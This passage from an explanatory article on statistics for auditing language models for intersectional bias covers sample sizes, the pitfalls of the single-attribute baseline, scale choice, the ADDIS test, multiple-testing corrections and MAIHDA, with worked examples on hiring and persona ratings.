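Here τ is the standard deviation of the true interaction across résumés, and *p* is the interview rate. More runs shrink only the second term. If τ is 10 points and *p* is 50%, detecting an average interaction of 5 points takes:

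| Résumés | Runs of each version | Answers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 3,171 | 1 | 3,171 |
| 200 | 19 | 3,800 |
| 50 | 169 | 8,450 |
| 20 | No number is enough | – |

Two hundred résumés are nearly as efficient as three thousand, and a team can write or collect 200. Using only 20 would make the test inconclusive no matter how much computing the tester paid for. Using few templates also makes the error bars unreliable. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluation statistics, advises against the usual normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred data points and finds that it also fails when questions come in clusters.

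τ and ρ vary too much between tests to reuse another test's values. When *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* grouped exam questions by subject, the median design effect was 1.88, but for one pair of models it was 31.5. A pilot with perhaps 50 résumés and a few runs of each version gives a rough estimate of τ and ρ. At temperature 0, where a model mostly repeats its answer, the pilot will probably show that extra runs add almost nothing and that the whole budget should go to new résumés.

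## Testing whether a combination is more than the sum of its parts

Many audits report an intersectional effect whenever a combination fares worse than each of its identities alone. Rahul and colleagues call this rule the *single-attribute baseline*. A combination can meet this rule even when its penalty is smaller than the sum of the penalties for each identity, as in the example of the disabled gay applicant.

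The rule can also detect an intersectional effect when the effects of two identities simply add up. Suppose a model rates people for anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it gives a Hindu woman 3 more points for anxiety and a Muslim man 4 more points for depression. A Muslim woman gets both increases and nothing else. Her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, which is more than either 3 or 4, so the rule counts this as an intersectional effect even though the two identities don't interact.

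The rule can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real interaction when the two effects have opposite signs. Suppose the model rates women 3 points higher for anxiety and Muslims 4 points lower. Adding these puts a Muslim woman 1 point below a Hindu man. If the model actually rates her 3 points below him, there is an interaction of −2 points. But her 3-point difference is smaller than the Muslim man's 4-point difference, so the rule misses the interaction.

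Rahul and colleagues prove when the first mistake occurs. Let **u** and **v** be the changes linked to the two identities, each a list with one number per outcome, and let **u** be the larger. If the identities simply add, the combination changes by **u** + **v**, and:

|**u** + **v**|² − |**u**|² = |**v**|² + 2**u**·**v**

The rule reports an effect whenever this value is positive. For two changes of equal size, this happens whenever the angle between them is below 120°. With a single outcome, such as an interview rate, two penalties that simply add together always meet the rule, while a penalty and a benefit that add together never do.

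Significance tests often fail to show whether identities interact because they test the wrong hypothesis. One common test shuffles the identity labels among the profiles and recalculates the result many times. This removes both the interaction between identities and the separate effect of each one. A small p-value therefore shows only that identity matters in some way, and a model with two separate biases and no interaction could produce the same result.

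### The answer depends on the scale

Even with a correct prediction to compare against, a tester has to decide what "adding up" means. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test two treatments together. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives three definitions of an interaction, based on differences, ratios and odds. The odds are the rate divided by one minus the rate, so an interview rate of 80% has odds of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. For the hypothetical rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%, the three definitions give:

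| Scale | Expected for a disabled gay applicant | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | 60 + 40 − 80 = 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Ratios | 60 × 40 ÷ 80 = 30% | 30% | None |
| Odds | 1.5 × 0.67 ÷ 4 = 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.71 times the expected odds |

The scale can even change the direction of the result. Suppose another model has rates of 80% for the base profile, 40% with either identity and 10% with both. The expected rate with both identities is 0% on the difference scale, so the applicant does better than expected. It is 20% on the ratio scale, so he does worse. It is 10% on the odds scale, so there is no interaction. A tester who chose the scale after seeing these results could publish any of the three conclusions.

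*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that when both identities affect the outcome, they always interact on the difference scale, the ratio scale or both. If the rate is *a* with neither identity, *b* and *c* with one identity each, and *d* with both, then having no interaction on the difference scale requires *d* = *b* + *c* − *a*, and having none on the ratio scale requires *d* = *bc*/*a*. Both can be true only if (*b* − *a*)(*c* − *a*) = 0, so at least one of the identities has no effect.

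Some interactions don't depend on the scale. In Pedulla's experiment, being gay lowered the recommended salary for a white man and raised it for a Black man. No choice of scale can make a decrease and an increase equal, so a reversal like this is stronger evidence of an interaction than two penalties of different sizes.

The right scale depends on what the tester wants to know. Differences show how many people a bias affects. If 1,000 disabled gay people apply, an interaction of +10 percentage points means 100 more interviews than the separate penalties would predict. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review of how early neurodevelopmental risks combine, notes that researchers generally agree on using differences for public health purposes. It recommends ratios when the causes act in successive stages.

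A hiring system can have stages too. One program might screen résumés and pass disabled applicants at three-quarters of the usual rate, and a second might pass gay applicants at half the usual rate, with neither reacting to the combination. If 80% of base profiles pass both stages, the rates will be 60% for disabled applicants, 40% for gay applicants and 30% for disabled gay applicants, as in the hypothetical table. The +10 points describe a real pattern in who gets an interview, but they don't show that any part of the system treats disabled gay applicants specially.

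With ratios, the result depends on whether the tester counts interviews or rejections. The rejection rates in the same table are 20%, 40%, 60% and 70%. Ratios now predict a rejection rate of 40 × 60 ÷ 20 = 120% for the combination, which is impossible, so an interaction appears that was absent when counting interviews. Differences and odds give an interaction of the same size either way, with the direction reversed. Odds also never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%, which makes them useful when rates are close to either limit. Kirk and colleagues used odds in their regressions on GPT-2.

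For most tests of hiring or medical decisions, differences are the best default, with odds as a second check. The tester should record this choice before running the model and publish the rates for all four cells. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a reporting guide for medical research, describes a similar layout that shows separate and joint effects so readers can assess more than one type of interaction.

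### A test for hundreds of pairs

Rahul and colleagues designed their test, ADDIS (Additive Intersectional Screen), to search many pairs of identities for interactions on the difference scale. They tried it on IndiPersona, the set of 10,000 Indian personas mentioned earlier. Each persona has six attributes: gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic class, religion, and caste or community. The researchers assigned these independently, except that they chose each persona's religion to fit the caste. The results therefore show how models respond to combinations of labels, but not how often bias affects real people in India.

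Each persona appears in one of 50 short scenes, such as a crowd waiting for a ferry, with a sentence for each attribute. The models rated every persona on 82 questionnaire items, which the researchers combined into nine trait scores, including extraversion, anxiety and depression. The six attributes form 971 pairs of values. The researchers excluded all 186 pairs of caste and religion, most of which had no personas, and 47 pairs of caste and class with fewer than 50 personas each. They tested the remaining 738 pairs.

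ADDIS works in four steps:

1. It fits a regression that predicts each persona's scores by adding the effects of all six attributes, with no interaction terms. Using only the two attributes in a pair would be risky. If a cell happened to contain more poor personas than usual, the effect of poverty could look like an interaction.
2. For each pair, it averages the gaps between the observed and predicted scores of everyone with both values. The overall size of these average gaps across the nine traits is the *additive residual distance*.
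3. It creates 2,000 comparison datasets without interactions. In each one, it keeps every persona's predicted scores, reverses the sign of that persona's gaps at random and adds them back. A real interaction pushes the gaps in a cell in the same direction, so random reversals cancel it out. The separate effects of the identities stay in the data because the predictions don't change.
4. It adjusts for the size of each cell, then flags a pair only if its result is larger than the largest result for any pair in 95% of the comparison datasets.

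Nobody knows which interactions real models have, so the researchers first tried the test on artificial data. They built datasets from models' real answers, kept the separate effect of each identity and removed every interaction. Any flag was then a false alarm. In other datasets, they added interactions of known size to see how many each method would find:

| Method | False flags per dataset | Added interactions found |
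|---|---|---|
| Single-attribute rule, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 48% |
| Single-attribute rule, comparison data that keep separate effects | 0.03 | 32% |
| ADDIS | 0.09 | 84% |

The middle row shows that the two mistakes have different causes. Better comparison data remove almost all the false alarms, but the rule still misses two-thirds of the real interactions because it measures the wrong distance. The rule does worst when a combination changes an outcome that neither identity affects alone. For one size of interaction, it detected 35% of these cases, while ADDIS detected 97%.

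The 84% may somewhat overstate how well ADDIS performs, because the researchers added interactions in the same pairs that ADDIS had flagged in real answers. An ordinary regression with an interaction term for each pair did nearly as well on the trait scores. It found 76% of the interactions and raised at least one false alarm in 9.3% of the datasets without interactions, compared with 8.7% for ADDIS. This regression used robust standard errors, which allow some cells to vary more than others. With conventional standard errors, its false-alarm rate was 36%. A tester who measures only an interview rate can therefore use a regression with robust errors, or a counterfactual quartet, instead of ADDIS.

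### Interactions in real models

On the real answers of the 13 open models, the single-attribute rule with shuffled labels flagged an average of 52 of the 738 pairs (7.1%), compared with 22 (3.0%) for ADDIS. Only about nine pairs appeared on both lists. In data with no interactions, the rule flagged more pairs, an average of 66. The rule's two averages cover different sets of models, but they suggest that the number of pairs it flags is a very weak indicator of interactions.

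Pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the pairs tested but a third of all flags. "Transgender person" interacted with both "queer" and "heterosexual" in all 13 models, and "man" interacted with "queer" in 12. The models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted, more agreeable and less anxious than the separate labels would predict.

These flags overlap, so counting them separately would overstate the number of discoveries. ADDIS starts its prediction from the average of all cells, and an unusual result in one cell also changes the predictions for its neighbours. In the hypothetical interview table, this method gives gaps of +2.5, −2.5, −2.5 and +2.5 points, although there is only one interaction. When Rahul and colleagues added the strongest pair, "transgender person" and "queer", to the regression, the interaction between "man" and "queer" remained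 significant in only 4 of the 12 models.

Five of the models also rated a second sample of 5,000 personas, which gives some idea of how reliable the flags are. About half of the flagged pairs were significant again. Some of the others may also be real, since the second sample was half the size of the first and had less chance of detecting them. The two transgender pairs were significant again in all five models.

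The follow-up with counterfactual quartets included two small changes in age and class that the researchers didn't expect to interact. They used the result as a yardstick:

| First change | Second change | Typical size of interaction | Models where it exceeds the yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person | Heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman | Heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
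| Brahmin to Dalit | Rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen | Middle class to upper middle class | 0.47 | (yardstick) |

The first two rows suggest that the large interaction depends specifically on the transgender label, since changing a man to a woman had a much smaller effect. The main search missed the interaction in the third row. Caste has so many values that its cells were small, and ADDIS flagged no pair involving caste in more than four models. With the quartets, most models rated poor Dalit personas as more conscientious than expected from the two labels' separate effects, and many rated them as less extraverted. A tester with a particular reason to care about an identity should therefore test it directly, even if a broad search finds little.

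The quartets also provided a check on HInter's hidden cases, in which an answer changes only when both words change. Every row of the table, including the yardstick, had such cases for every model, so their presence couldn't distinguish the large interactions from the small one.

### Rounded answers and changed wording

All the real answers in this study were whole numbers, and rounding can create an interaction even when the underlying effects simply add. Suppose a model's underlying rating is 2.2, the model rounds to the nearest whole number, and two identities each add 0.2. Either identity alone gives 2.4, which still rounds to 2. Both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3, so only the combination changes the answer.

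In artificial data with rounded answers, ADDIS raised at least one false alarm in 20% of the datasets, four times the intended rate. This excludes flags for pairs in which rounding alone should create a detectable interaction. Including them raises the rate to 40%, the figure implied by the researchers' original study plan. The other published methods they tried raised false alarms in at least 73% of datasets. Rahul and colleagues recommend confirming any single flagged pair with an ordinal model, a type of regression designed for answers on a short scale. They did this for the three main gender and orientation pairs, and the directions stayed the same.

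Prompt wording is a more serious problem for describing the bias. With the original prompts, 10 of the 13 models rated queer transgender personas as less anxious than the separate labels would predict. The researchers then retested 12 models on a smaller sample with two new versions of every prompt. Seven of the 12 gave lower anxiety ratings than predicted with the original wording, five with the first new version and only one with the second. Gender identity and orientation still interacted in most of the models, so the evidence that these labels interact is much stronger than the evidence about the direction of the interaction.

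### Correcting for many tests

When no interaction exists, a test at the 5% level still raises a false alarm 5% of the time. With 81 pairs and no real interactions, a tester can expect 81 × 0.05, or about four, false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one, called the *family-wise error rate*, is 1 − 0.95⁸¹, or about 98%. A report that highlights only its most striking pair will therefore almost always show a statistically significant result, even if none of the interactions are real.

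The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 81 tests, a p-value has to be below 0.00062. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the family-wise error rate is at most 81 × 0.00062, or 5%. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend the correction for independent groups and warn that overlapping groups need more care. When groups overlap, the correction still keeps the error rate within 5%, but it can be stricter than necessary. ADDIS avoids some of this unneeded strictness by comparing each pair with the largest result in datasets that have the same overlaps.

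Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/81, the next with 0.05/80 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a different aim. It keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs at or below 5%, so it allows more mistakes when there are more discoveries. It finds the last p-value in the list that is within its limit and flags every pair up to that point. Suppose the four smallest of 81 p-values are:

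| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.00062 | 0.00062 | 0.00062 |
| 0.0010 | 0.00062 | 0.00063 | 0.00123 |
| 0.0015 | 0.00062 | 0.00063 | 0.00185 |
| 0.0030 | 0.00062 | 0.00064 | 0.00247 |

If all the larger p-values are also above their limits, Bonferroni and Holm flag one pair and Benjamini–Hochberg flags three. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search whose results the tester will check on new résumés. Holm's method is safer for a public claim about a particular pair.

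These corrections don't help if the p-values are wrong. When Rahul and colleagues analysed each questionnaire item separately, regressions with conventional standard errors produced a false positive in every dataset, even after a Bonferroni correction. With robust standard errors, the share of datasets with a false positive fell to 3.3%. Treating repeated runs of one résumé as independent answers would cause the same kind of problem.

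Testers also need to count every test they run. Checking 81 pairs on three models with four outcomes each takes 972 tests. Choosing a few pairs in advance is often better. With three planned pairs, each p-value only has to be below 0.017, and the test needs far fewer answers per cell.

### Pulling small cells towards the prediction

Another approach is to make extreme results from small cells less extreme, as MAIHDA (multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy) does. Health researchers developed it to study inequalities between many small groups. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated data for 33,000 people, divided by sex, race, education, income and age into 384 groups, some with fewer than ten members.

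The analysis fits two models. The first measures how much of the variation in the outcome lies between groups. The second adds the separate effect of each attribute, and any variation that remains between groups is what the sum of those effects can't explain. If adding the separate effects reduced the variance between groups from 100 to 10, they would account for 90% of that variance.

The second model also estimates how far each group is from its additive prediction. It treats these gaps as random draws centred on zero and pulls each one towards zero, by more when the group is small:

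estimated gap = observed gap × *V* / (*V* + *E*/*n*)

*V* is the variance of the true gaps across groups, *E* is the variance of a single answer and *n* is the number of answers from the group. For an interview rate near 50%, *E* is about 0.25. If true gaps typically measure 5 percentage points, *V* is 0.05² = 0.0025, and an observed gap of 20 points becomes:

| Answers from the group | Estimated gap |
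|---|---|
| 25 | 4 points |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 400 | 16 points |

*Intersectionality and benefit receipt*, a study that uses MAIHDA, lists protection against false positives in small groups as one of the method's advantages. But in the artificial data with rounded answers, MAIHDA still produced at least one false positive in 97% of 30 datasets. It pulls estimates towards zero, which makes extreme errors rarer but doesn't limit the chance of at least one false positive.

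The method can also understate a real exception. If a model treats almost every group additively but penalises one small group severely, the formula will pull that group's result towards zero along with the rest. People testing language models can collect more answers for any group that looks unusual, which health researchers usually cannot do. MAIHDA is therefore most useful for a large test with randomly assigned attributes, where it can show which of many small groups to examine more closely.

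### Whether addition is the right standard

Some scholars would object that a test for interactions misunderstands intersectionality. *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (2022) notes that the definition of intersectionality is often debated, and cites a broad description of it as a "knowledge project" about power and inequality. A gap between an observed and a predicted interview rate captures very little of what that description covers.

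According to Evans and colleagues, intersectionality concerns what people experience at a particular intersection, such as a form of discrimination aimed only at Black women, whereas a regression measures how such experiences affect one outcome. People may face a distinctive kind of treatment and still have the outcome predicted by adding the separate effects of their identities. Evans and colleagues therefore argue that failing to find an interaction "neither proves nor disproves" that intersectional experiences exist.

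A language model could likewise reject disabled applicants as less productive, gay applicants as a poor fit for the team, and disabled gay applicants for a third reason that it applies to nobody else. The drop in interview rate for disabled gay applicants might still exactly equal the sum of the drops for the two identities separately. To detect the third reason, a tester has to study the model's writing as well as its decisions.

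Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, defend the focus on interactions. They distinguish *multiple discrimination*, in which separate biases add up, from *intersectional discrimination*, in which only the interaction matters, and they call it *compounded discrimination* when both are present. The distinction matters legally because someone who faces two separate biases can complain about each, while someone who faces discrimination only because of the combination may have no claim under laws that consider one ground at a time, as the General Motors plaintiffs found.

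The researchers then tested whether existing fairness measures can distinguish these types. They generated five sets of 10,000 loan decisions with different kinds of bias and applied four measures based on gaps between groups. All four scored the additive bias higher than the intersectional one, and the compounded bias highest. This order is weak evidence that the measures respond more strongly to one type, because it also depends on how strong the researchers made each bias. More importantly, the scores rose steadily when they strengthened either type, so a high score can't show which type is present.

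Their formal definition has a problem of its own. It counts discrimination as intersectional only if race and gender each have no effect on average. These hypothetical interview rates show what that requires:

| Type of bias | White man | White woman | Black man | Black woman | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate penalties | 80% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 |
| Penalty only for Black women | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
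| Penalty for white women and Black men | 80% | 60% | 60% | 80% | +40 points |

Only the last row meets the definition. In the second row, women have a lower average rate than men, and Black applicants have a lower average rate than white applicants, because Black women are counted in both lower averages. Under the definition, this would count as compounded discrimination, although it is the most obvious example of harm to a single intersectional group. Describing which cells have lower rates is clearer than relying on a category name.

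One of Kanubala and Valera's real examples shows how easy it is to rely on the single-attribute rule without noticing. They cite a field experiment in which women with Turkish names got fewer interviews than women with German names, and Turkish-named women who wore a headscarf got fewer still. They describe this as an inseparable interaction, but separate penalties for the name and the headscarf would produce the same pattern. Telling the two explanations apart requires results for women with German names who wore a headscarf, and their account of the experiment doesn't include any.

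Purely additive effects can still be harmful. In the first row, the interaction is zero, but Black women get interviews half as often as white men. An employer who fixed only interactions would leave this system unchanged.

Himmelreich and colleagues propose judging harm without an additive prediction, by checking whether a model meets the same minimum standard of performance for every group. Most fairness measures instead compare groups with one another or with an average. A minimum standard suits tests of medical advice, since every patient needs correct advice, but it suits hiring less well because an employer has a limited number of interviews and a fair share depends on what other applicants get.

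Their proposal also deals with small groups, whose observed rates can be far from the true ones. For a group with *n* answers and an observed rate *m*, they calculate a range of:

*m* ± 1.64√(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*)

An "optimist" assumes the model is fair unless the whole range is below the standard, while a "pessimist" assumes it is unfair unless the whole range is above it. Suppose the standard is correct advice 80% of the time, and a model gives correct advice to 14 of 20 disabled gay patients (70%). The range is 53% to 87%, so the model passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. With 280 correct answers out of 400, the range narrows to 66% to 74%, and the model fails both.

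A test can find "no significant interaction" just because the tester collected too little data. If the estimated interaction is +2 points with a 95% interval from −8 to +12, the test hasn't shown that the identities' effects simply add together. To show that, the tester can decide in advance how large an interaction would matter, perhaps 5 points in either direction, and collect enough answers for the whole interval to fit inside those limits.
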